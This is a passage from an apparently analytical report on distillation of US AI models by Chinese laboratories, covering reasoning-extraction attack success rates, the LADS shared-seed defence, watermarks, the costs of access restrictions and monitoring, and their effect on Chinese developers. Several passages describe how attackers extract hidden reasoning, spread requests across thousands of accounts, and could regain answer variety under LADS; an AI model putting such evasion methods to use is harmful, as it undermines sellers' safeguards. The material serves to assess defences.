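| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
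| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If these were success rates for single attempts, an attacker would now need about 500 attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request, up from about two, and about 110 to recover it from the current request, up from about four. A distiller who made a million attempts on current requests could still succeed 9,000 times, but so many failures should be easy to notice.

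Unlike Anthropic's count, the test could include successful attacks that the safeguards had missed, because OpenAI ran the attacks itself and knew about every attempt. But it covered only the attacks that six models came up with, and a team of engineers at a rival laboratory might find others. OpenAI was also testing its own product.

Real attacks can be spread across many users who each send only a few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, or about four each. OpenAI doesn't say how many succeeded. It responded by adding checks that hold back text that might expose reasoning and tightening protections between users, organisations and model families. At the end of September, it still had to bring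 partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard.

Google also had to fix its protection of hidden reasoning after the researchers reported their attack. It shares information about distillation attempts with OpenAI and Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, though Google declined to comment on the arrangement. Sharing this information matters because distillers move between sellers. The arrangement was already running in April, so the companies had some way to share warnings before the US agencies urged them to do so in September.

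### Giving every account the same answer

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't try to identify distillers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes those choices. Normally every request gets a new seed. Under their method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), the seller picks the seed as follows:

1. The seller sorts questions into groups, or "buckets", with similar meanings.
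2. When an account asks a question, the seller finds the right bucket and counts how many questions the account has asked in it.
3. A secret function turns the bucket and the count into a seed.

A customer who asks the same question three times gets three different seeds, so the answers vary as usual. But the first question in a bucket gets the same seed on every account. A distiller who submits the same problem from 50 accounts, hoping for 50 different solutions, may therefore get the same solution 50 times.

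The loss of variety matters because a student that trains on repeated answers is worse at new problems. In the simplest version, which doesn't use buckets, suppose a distiller has K accounts and gets T answers from each. With ordinary sampling, the bound on the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to

1 ÷ √(K × T).

With shared seeds, all the accounts get the same T answers, so the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. For a distiller with 100 accounts, the bound is √100 = 10 times as large as it would be with separate seeds.

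Bucketing replaces the number of accounts in the formula with N, the number of buckets that the distiller's questions fall into. It also adds some error to the bound, because questions in the same bucket aren't identical. LADS therefore does the most harm to a distiller whose accounts far outnumber its topics. That might describe a laboratory that used 3,500 accounts to collect solutions to one kind of maths problem, but probably not Moonshot, which forwarded its customers' varied questions.

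Diao and colleagues tested LADS on small student models, using a large Qwen model as the teacher. They wrote each problem from standard maths and programming sets in ten ways. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave questions in the same bucket a shared seed only 70% of the time. The table shows the students' scores before and after training.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain kept |
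| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH (harder maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH (harder maths) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students kept more than half of their gains in every case, so LADS would slow a distiller down but not make distillation pointless. In a separate test with image models, the effect depended heavily on how completely the accounts shared their randomness and how accurately the seller sorted requests. With full sharing and perfect sorting, the score for how far the student's images differed from real ones rose from 8.5 to 29.8, but it rose only to 9.2 when both were 70%.

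A distiller who worked out how the seller sorts questions could also get some of the variety back, for example by sending all its similar questions through one account. That would make the account easier to detect, so LADS might work best alongside monitoring.

LADS would give less varied answers to some honest users, such as a university that puts similar questions to a model through many accounts. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such users a separate form of access. Most people have only one account and would notice no difference. This is an advantage over methods that make every answer slightly worse as training data, which can lower quality for everyone.

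### What a watermark can do

The kind of watermark that Chang and colleagues tested can help prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. The evidence could still deter a developer that fears a lawsuit or sanctions, but it would matter less to one that expects neither. Suing a Chinese parent company is difficult even with good evidence.

A watermark is in the visible text, so it covers the final answers that the reasoning safeguards leave exposed, and it stays in the text if someone sells a record of the conversation.

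### What hiding the reasoning leaves exposed

A customer who pays for a computer program has to receive the program. The customer also has to receive Claude's output when Claude works as an agent, for example by searching a company's files, running a test and fixing the error it finds. The customer's software often runs these steps and sends Claude the results, so it can record the whole sequence except Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax's campaign targeted this kind of coding and tool use.

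To test how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps a student model, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on the teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's contained only what a normal user sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

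OpenAI then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the copy with the exact reasoning now did better only when both could use the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better when they had less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of skills useful for cyberattacks. But the study suggests that a laboratory able to do its own further training can get much of the benefit from what any customer sees.

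The LADS experiments support this. Diao and colleagues switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so the students learned only from its ordinary answers. Under ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-Math-7B still rose from 23.7% to 73.2% on school maths. This is less surprising given that the answer to a maths problem usually includes the working. A weak student also has more to gain than a leading laboratory's model.

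Some uses of a teacher model barely depend on its reasoning. For example, a laboratory that has Claude grade its student model's attempts needs only the grades. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation consists of using a model to process and refine existing data, which many APIs can do. He thinks the benefits are very uneven, and that a laboratory with no training process of its own for a particular skill can gain a lot from a small amount of a leading model's data.

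A seller could hide more, for example by dropping the summaries of the reasoning, but honest customers would then find it harder to check the model's work. The seller has even less control over the trade in records of customers' conversations, which makes distillation hard to stop entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). For some models, Anthropic ties hidden reasoning to the account that created it, so someone who buys a record can't use that part from an unrelated account, but can still train on the questions, code and final answers.

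## What does each policy cost the seller and its customers?

Anthropic estimates that refusing Chinese-owned buyers costs it a small share of its revenue. Monitoring may cost a seller more if it covers everyone, because other customers object when the seller stores their conversations. Each policy also harms people who pose no threat, and that harm is much harder to measure in money.

### The revenue Anthropic gave up

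When Anthropic introduced its ownership test in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later spoke of several hundred million dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI*. That may be a higher estimate or just looser wording.

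Press reports of the executive's remark don't make clear whether the figure is annual. The table is based on the assumption that it is, and that "low hundreds of millions" means $200 million to $300 million. The 2025 revenue comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The later figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same prospectus by the blogger thezvi.

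| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Estimated loss as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% to 6.5% |
| 12 months to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 0.6% to 0.9% |

The second row may understate the lost revenue, because sales to Chinese-owned companies could have grown along with the seller's other sales. If they had kept their 2025 share of total sales, they would have brought in $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because many Chinese companies were already choosing Chinese AI.

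The real loss may be smaller than the executive's figure, partly because some refused buyers kept paying Anthropic. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions that they used through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Anthropic also avoids the expense of running the model for customers it refuses, so it loses less profit than revenue. The company warned in its prospectus that it might not get enough computing power to serve its customers adequately, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When computing power is short, Anthropic can use the chips that would have served a Chinese-owned retailer to serve another customer.

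Hughes (2025) reports in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that the company knew its decision could send business to competitors.

### Trillions of tokens

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had also given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens is worth $4 million if all of it is input and $20 million if all of it is output, before discounts.

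If "several trillion" means five trillion, the tokens would be worth $20 million to $100 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so even the higher figure is only about 0.6% of that. Distillers often want the most capable model, which costs more. The software developer Willison (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, five trillion tokens would be worth $50 million to $250 million.

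These tokens are a poor measure of what it costs to refuse buyers by country. Anthropic lost them by cutting off distillers, and a seller that accepts Chinese-owned customers has to do that too. OpenAI gave up similar revenue when it suspended users linked to Alibaba. Some of the traffic might have earned less than the list price, since proxy operators look for trial credits, discounts and flat-rate plans.

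### Customers cut off by location

The best-documented harm to a legitimate customer comes from a location rule. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Claude, which they had used through the bank's internal AI platform. According to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, Goldman consulted Anthropic and then interpreted its contract strictly to mean that staff in Hong Kong shouldn't use any Anthropic product. Reuters reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said Claude had never been officially "supported" there.

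Goldman is an American bank, and nothing suggests that its Hong Kong staff were distilling Claude or working for the Chinese army. They could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Digital Today. The bankers therefore lost one of three good tools, and Anthropic lost some usage to OpenAI and Google. When Goldman helped lead Anthropic's share sale that autumn, its Hong Kong staff still couldn't use Claude.

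Individuals lost more, because they had no employer to give them another model. On October 1, 2026, users in Hong Kong began to report that Anthropic had closed accounts they used through a VPN. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, says that nobody had disclosed how many accounts were closed. Inc. Russia describes similar closures in Russia, including the accounts of subscribers who paid $200 a month and had connected from the same foreign address for over a year. CNews did not find many complaints from Russian users in early October, so Anthropic may have closed fewer accounts there than Inc. Russia suggests.

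These users were breaking Anthropic's rules, and some probably knew it. But a programmer who pays full price and writes ordinary code causes none of the harm the rules were meant to prevent. Anthropic's notice let users appeal or export their conversations, which is some help to those who lost their accounts in the middle of a project.

Blocking by country also affects travellers, who have a better claim to be innocent. Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says that Anthropic had recently blocked people travelling to mainland China or Hong Kong. An American consultant who uses Claude every day would have to do a week's work in Hong Kong without it.

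It is less clear what happened to Chinese citizens elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Chinese citizens who live in supported countries. If the users who lost their accounts lived in Singapore or London, Anthropic misapplied its rules. However, it may have had other evidence that they were in China.

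The clearest mismatch between the rule and its purpose is in Ukraine. Anthropic's regional policy excludes Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, without distinguishing Russian-occupied areas from cities that Ukraine holds. According to *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, residents of the city of Zaporizhzhia lost access on both mobile and fixed connections. A firm registered in Zaporizhzhia that moved its programmers to Lviv to escape the war would still be excluded, because its place of registration counts too. Western companies often restrict whole regions because that is easier than tracking a front line.

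All of these cases are about location or possibly nationality, and none are about who owns a company. The absence of ownership cases doesn't show that ownership tests rarely block innocent firms, because a joint venture that Anthropic refused has little reason to tell the press that an American seller thinks China controls it.

The widest loss of access came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to the US order against foreign nationals. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). If a seller can't tell the excluded customers from everyone else, a restriction can cost it far more than the sales the restriction was meant to stop.

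### Checking who the buyers are

A seller has to find out who owns its customers whether it blocks the Chinese-owned ones or monitors them. The cost of checking depends mostly on how many customers it checks. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025. A year later, according to Financial Express, just over 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months.

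Some invented but plausible numbers give a sense of scale. If tracing the owners of one customer takes five hours, and a member of staff works 1,800 hours a year at a cost of $150,000, then the seller needs:

- 33 people, at about $5 million a year, to check the 11,900 large customers once
- 833 people, at about $125 million a year, to check all 300,000.

Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, so the second option would take nearly a sixth of a workforce that size. A seller would presumably automate the easy cases and keep its staff for the hard ones. But it can't safely ignore small customers, because a shell company that supplies a proxy may look small at first. Checks on business customers also miss employees with personal subscriptions, like the engineers at ByteDance.

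Selling under monitoring adds the cost of watching customers. If the seller accepts 1,000 customers and one analyst can follow 20, it needs 50 analysts, who cost $7.5 million a year at the same rate. That is at most 4% of revenue of $200 million to $300 million, so staff costs alone are a weak reason to refuse these customers.

Honest customers bear part of the burden too, because they have to hand over documents, answer questions and sometimes wait. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic looks at signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, so a customer who forgot to change a laptop's time zone back after a trip to Shanghai could look suspicious.

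Spending on compliance doesn't guarantee success either. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises the prospectus's warnings about China, in which Anthropic admits that its export-control compliance measures hadn't always worked and that it had voluntarily reported its own breaches to the authorities.

### Blocked requests and stored conversations

Classifiers also block some honest customers' requests by mistake. Anthropic says its distillation classifier wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of requests. At that rate, it would block about $17 million of legitimate use in a quarter like the third of 2026, assuming the blocked requests were worth as much as any others. Customers could lose more than that, since one blocked request can stop a half-finished automated job.

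Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, but the amount is small. A coding assistant might send 100,000 tokens of a project with a question, which would cost 40 cents on Opus 5.5 if Anthropic billed for all the input. Most developers would mind the interruption more than the charge. According to Clubic, several developers also had to rewrite their software to suit the new safeguards.

Data storage may be the biggest drawback of monitoring. Anthropic required 30-day storage for its strongest models, so customers couldn't have zero data retention (where the seller stores nothing) in any workspace or cloud subscription where those models were available. They could keep it for older models. Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy by recording every access to the stored data in a log that its reviewers can't alter.

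Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes independent tests of AI models, also declined because it would have had to expose its private test questions. Its refusal affected the public too, which went without an outside check on a powerful new model.

Anthropic partly backed down on its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies had complained they couldn't easily use the best models with sensitive information, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could therefore go to OpenAI instead.

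It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost this way. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which the blogger thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards. He lists the storage rule among the likely causes, along with unpopular versions of Opus, a strong competitor in GPT-6 Astra and perhaps a summer lull. If the rule cost Anthropic 1% of its third-quarter revenue, it lost about $170 million, close to the low end of what the executive expected the ownership test to cost in total.

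But a seller can accept Chinese-owned customers without storing everyone's data. If it wanted records only to monitor those customers, it could require storage from them alone. They would lose some privacy in return for access, with no loss to other customers. Anthropic imposed the storage rule even though it refuses Chinese-owned customers, because it was also worried about other kinds of misuse.

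Cloud partners bear some of these costs. Amazon, for example, has to provide the storage and reviewers for Fable traffic on Bedrock. A cloud provider also has to turn away Chinese-owned customers who want Claude, though it can often sell them a different model.

### Do refused customers go to Chinese models?

Critics of refusal say it loses customers and developers in Asia to Chinese competitors. In June 2026, after the US order against foreign nationals, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might turn to AI from their own countries. He added that China has its own models but Europe has no real equivalent. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on customers around the world adopting their best models.

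Both were discussing a government order. A customer refused by only one company can turn to another American seller, and in the reported cases many did. Goldman's bankers kept ChatGPT and Gemini. Inc. Russia says that many users who lost Claude moved to OpenAI, although OpenAI doesn't officially serve Russia either. Outside China, Anthropic's rule has therefore probably helped its American competitors more than its Chinese ones. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule, refused customers would have few alternatives to Chinese models, and the critics' argument would be much stronger.

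Price would draw many customers to Chinese models even if no seller refused them. In September 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Exame, which cites Fortune. Even Opus 5.5, at $20, costs about 23 times as much as DeepSeek's model. A delivery company whose chatbot writes a billion tokens a month would pay $20,000 for Opus and $870 for DeepSeek. The gap in cost per job may be narrower, since a weaker model can take more attempts.

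A rising share for Chinese models outside China therefore wouldn't show that restrictions had caused the rise. Kimi K3 has gained users in the United States, where anyone can buy Claude. A better test would compare Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, which can't buy Claude, with locally owned ones, which can. Both groups face the same prices. Suppose that after September 2025 the share using mainly Chinese models rose by 15 percentage points among the local companies and by 20 points among the Chinese-owned ones. Price and quality would then explain most of the rise among the Chinese-owned companies. The restriction would explain at most the extra five points, which could also have another cause, such as pressure from Beijing to use Chinese technology.

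The long-term argument is that developers stay with the tools they learned on, which is plausible for a company that has built its whole product around one model. But many programmers switch easily, as some did from Claude to OpenAI or Gemini, so an American seller might win them back later with a better model. It might also lose Chinese-owned companies whatever it does. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned investors that Beijing could respond to US restrictions by limiting access to American models or demand for them.

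Supporters of refusal reply that these customers would have become competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that distillation could let others launch products at lower cost and make Claude less distinctive. On the company's own figures, a small loss of other revenue would justify refusing the sales. If the sales were worth $300 million a year, losing more than about 0.9% of its present revenue from other customers would outweigh them. If the sales would have grown to $2.3 billion, the break-even point is nearer 7%.

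That calculation should count only the damage that refusal prevents. Alibaba had millions of exchanges with Claude while Anthropic was refusing to sell to it, so much of the damage from distillation would happen under either policy. Most Chinese-owned companies also don't develop AI models. If a Chinese-owned online shop uses Claude to write better product descriptions, it may take customers from an American shop but not from Anthropic, which could sell to both. Refusing to sell to the Chinese-owned shop therefore benefits its American competitor and loses Anthropic revenue.

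## Does losing access slow Chinese developers?

Chinese programmers who lost access to OpenAI's models in July 2024 kept working with open-weight ones, at first mostly Meta's. Within a year, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models that ranked among the world's best, as Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. OpenAI's block may have brought those models some users, but it doesn't explain their quality. The Chinese government had been spending heavily on the industry for years, including nearly $100 billion on a semiconductor fund since 2014.

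The alternatives have improved since then. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's widely followed coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that K3 needs advanced chips in a data centre, nearly all of them American designs, and that Moonshot charges more for it than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their flagships. A programmer who loses Claude can therefore carry on working with a somewhat weaker tool, though perhaps without saving much money.

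A company that trains its own models has more to lose, because it may use Claude or GPT to help train them as well as for other work.

### What developers do with American answers

Reuters published two investigations of this in November 2026. For the first, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had become normal industrial practice. NDTV, which carried the report, describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for AI agents that work together on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work itself.

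A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters anonymously that American models are attractive because they need to answer a difficult question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer as often as it likes. A team that loses access therefore loses only new answers, which matter most when a newer American model can do things the old one couldn't.

These projects mostly used older OpenAI models to improve small students at particular tasks, so they reveal little about the leading Chinese models.

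### The late models

Reuters's second investigation, on November 26, examined delays and relied on anonymous sources familiar with the companies. The Business Times carried it as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same week, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) relayed an internal estimate by researchers at DeepSeek. The table lists each claim and its source.

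| Developer | Delay | Cause given | Source | Had it happened by November 26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | partly, better safeguards against distillation | two anonymous people for the delay, one of them for the cause | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.5 slips to the first quarter of 2027 or later | US limits on overseas computing | the same one person | no, a forecast |
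| Moonshot | interval between major releases grows from six months to 12 or more | loss of all overseas computing | anonymous, familiar with Moonshot | no, and it depends on a complete loss |
| DeepSeek | lag behind the best American models grows from 3–6 months to nine | complete loss of distillation | internal estimate, reported second-hand | no, and it depends on a complete loss |

Only the first delay had already happened, and only one anonymous person links it to distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* blames it on reduced access to chips, but the dates make that unlikely to be the main cause. GLM-5.5 was already due in November when the US rule on overseas data centres took effect on November 19. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until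 February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. Some of them may have stopped early to be safe.

The word "partly" is also consistent with ordinary engineering trouble. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 that same week, so its customers got a new model in November, though not the one Zhipu had planned. The company says GLM-5.4 matches much larger models.

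Moonshot's problem is mainly computing power. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the same six-month interval would put K4 in January 2027. K4 could slip to mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas data centres, because it can't fully replace them inside China, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. Moonshot has already given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

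OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards seem to have changed where Moonshot gets its training data. GSMinfo says that when those two companies' models became harder to distill, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's. If that is right, Moonshot lost only the advantage of distilling its preferred models over the next best ones. The loss would be much larger if every American seller had equally good safeguards.

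Moonshot released K2.5 and K3 on its usual schedule after Anthropic introduced its ownership test, a country-based restriction, in September 2025. K3 might have been better or come out earlier without the test, but there is no visible sign of that. The reports of trouble came only after Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products in ways that made distillation harder for every account, whoever owns it.

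### Computing and copying affect different stages

Developers build a model in two stages. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training improves it at particular tasks, and distillation, which means training on another model's answers, is most useful at this stage. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation would therefore have an effect sooner, on the updates that Chinese laboratories release between flagship models. Limits on overseas computing would do more to delay the flagship models.

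Zhipu doesn't fit this neatly, because its update came out and its flagship was late. But a flagship also needs post-training, and Zhipu may have prepared most of GLM-5.4's training data before the safeguards improved.

The limits on computing won't affect every developer equally. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain a long training run at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

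Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. But he thinks the switch to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry harder to restrict, so a policy that delays Chinese developers for a year or two may have less effect on them later.

### How much does copying contribute?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and each side had an interest in the answer it gave.

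The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the top American laboratories by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the method. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, that gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, before accounting for distillation.

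80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the benefit as equivalent to four times as many chips. The two figures agree if every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. If r is the American advantage in computing power, the expected gap is

13 × log(r) ÷ log(16) months.

At r = 16, the formula gives a gap of 13 months. If distillation helps as much as having four times as many chips, r falls to 4 and the gap to 6.5 months, which is close to what most people observe.

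That close match makes the estimate look more certain than it is. American companies often hold back their best models for months before release, so the ChinaTalk article adds two months to the usual seven-month gap. If China is nine months behind, distillation and every other form of catching up account for only four months. Either distillation contributes less than IFP thinks, or something besides a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese laboratories back.

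IFP also had little direct evidence. It relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments measuring how much small models learn from a large one. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But DeepSeek owned the large model and could use its full reasoning, and the small model was weak to begin with. A laboratory whose model is already nearly as capable as Claude has less to learn from it, and converting a maths score into an estimate in months requires further assumptions.

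Other estimates are similar. Researchers put China about three to six months behind, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate of nine months implies a loss of three to six months. Their figure is the most interesting because it was internal, so they had little reason to exaggerate how much they relied on American models. But it reached the public only through several other people.

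### What else keeps China close

Sceptics point to original Chinese research. Moonshot says K3's improvements came from a new architecture, not distillation. That claim is weak evidence on its own, given Anthropic's detailed accusations, but Chinese laboratories undoubtedly do original research. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research that makes models more efficient, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention. China also has plenty of talent. More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the NeurIPS conference, though that figure doesn't show how many of them work in China.

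Efficiency probably can't explain the whole catch-up. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI argues that there is no obvious reason why laboratories with little computing power would find better methods faster than those with a lot, which can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories.

Even if a seller stopped all distillation, Chinese developers would have other ways to follow American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, staff who change jobs, and reconstruction from public information. For example, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Developers who wait a few months can also buy some of the same training data and practice tasks for less than the first buyers paid.

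ByteDance is the closest thing to a test in a real company. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing the company to fall behind. His admission supports the view that distillation matters, and he has no wish to favor Anthropic. But he gave no figure for how far behind the company was falling, and other things at the company may have changed at the same time.

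Zhang's reasons suggest that losing access may set a laboratory back a year but lead it to develop better training methods of its own, a benefit that estimates of the delay in months leave out. The Chinese technology site LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking hard. The Information reported a simpler motive, avoiding trouble with the White House. ByteDance can withstand a year's delay because it has other businesses, but a start-up that has to impress investors with its next release may not survive one.

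Start-ups may need distillation more than large companies do. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories are short of good data, while those inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. It noted that Anthropic hadn't publicly accused any large company. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest campaign of all, which suggests that large companies distill too, despite having more data.

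### Why the gap can't settle it

The size of the gap depends on which models and periods are compared. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In another comparison, it found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

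Estimates of how far Chinese developers lag can differ even for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute put DeepSeek V4-Pro, along with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, matched V4-Pro with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI found that V4-Pro nearly equalled the best American models at maths but was weaker at abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software. The UK institute found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, while CAISI found that it had widened.

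By late November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models looked larger. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of that difference reflects a jump by American developers and a recent change in how the index works, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it can't all be attributed to restrictions.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level. If Moonshot's next flagship takes 12 months instead of six, the forward-looking gap has already grown, but tests of released models won't show it yet.

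Nor does the size of the gap reveal its cause. IFP's figures and the formula above give a simple illustration:

| Chinese computing power | What distillation is worth | Expected gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as now | four times the chips | 6.5 months |
| halved | four times the chips | 9.75 months |
| as now | twice the chips | 9.75 months |
| halved | nothing | 16.25 months |

Someone who saw the gap grow to nearly ten months couldn't tell whether the chip rules or the safeguards had caused it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese abilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and focus on the size of each.

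Comparing developers would be more informative. ByteDance says it has stopped distilling other companies' models, so new safeguards against distillation should barely affect it, but it rents Nvidia chips abroad. Zhipu and DeepSeek are better prepared to lose overseas computing, and Anthropic has accused both of distillation. If ByteDance keeps its pace during 2027 while Zhipu and DeepSeek fall behind, the safeguards are the more likely cause. If ByteDance and Moonshot slow down most, the cause is probably the loss of overseas chips. With so few companies, one failed training run could still distort the comparison.

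### When a weaker model is good enough

A delay of several months matters a great deal to a company that sells AI models, but it may matter much less to an army. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research from the Jamestown Foundation, and found that researchers linked to the military widely used distillation. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes two projects, neither of which used a leading American model.

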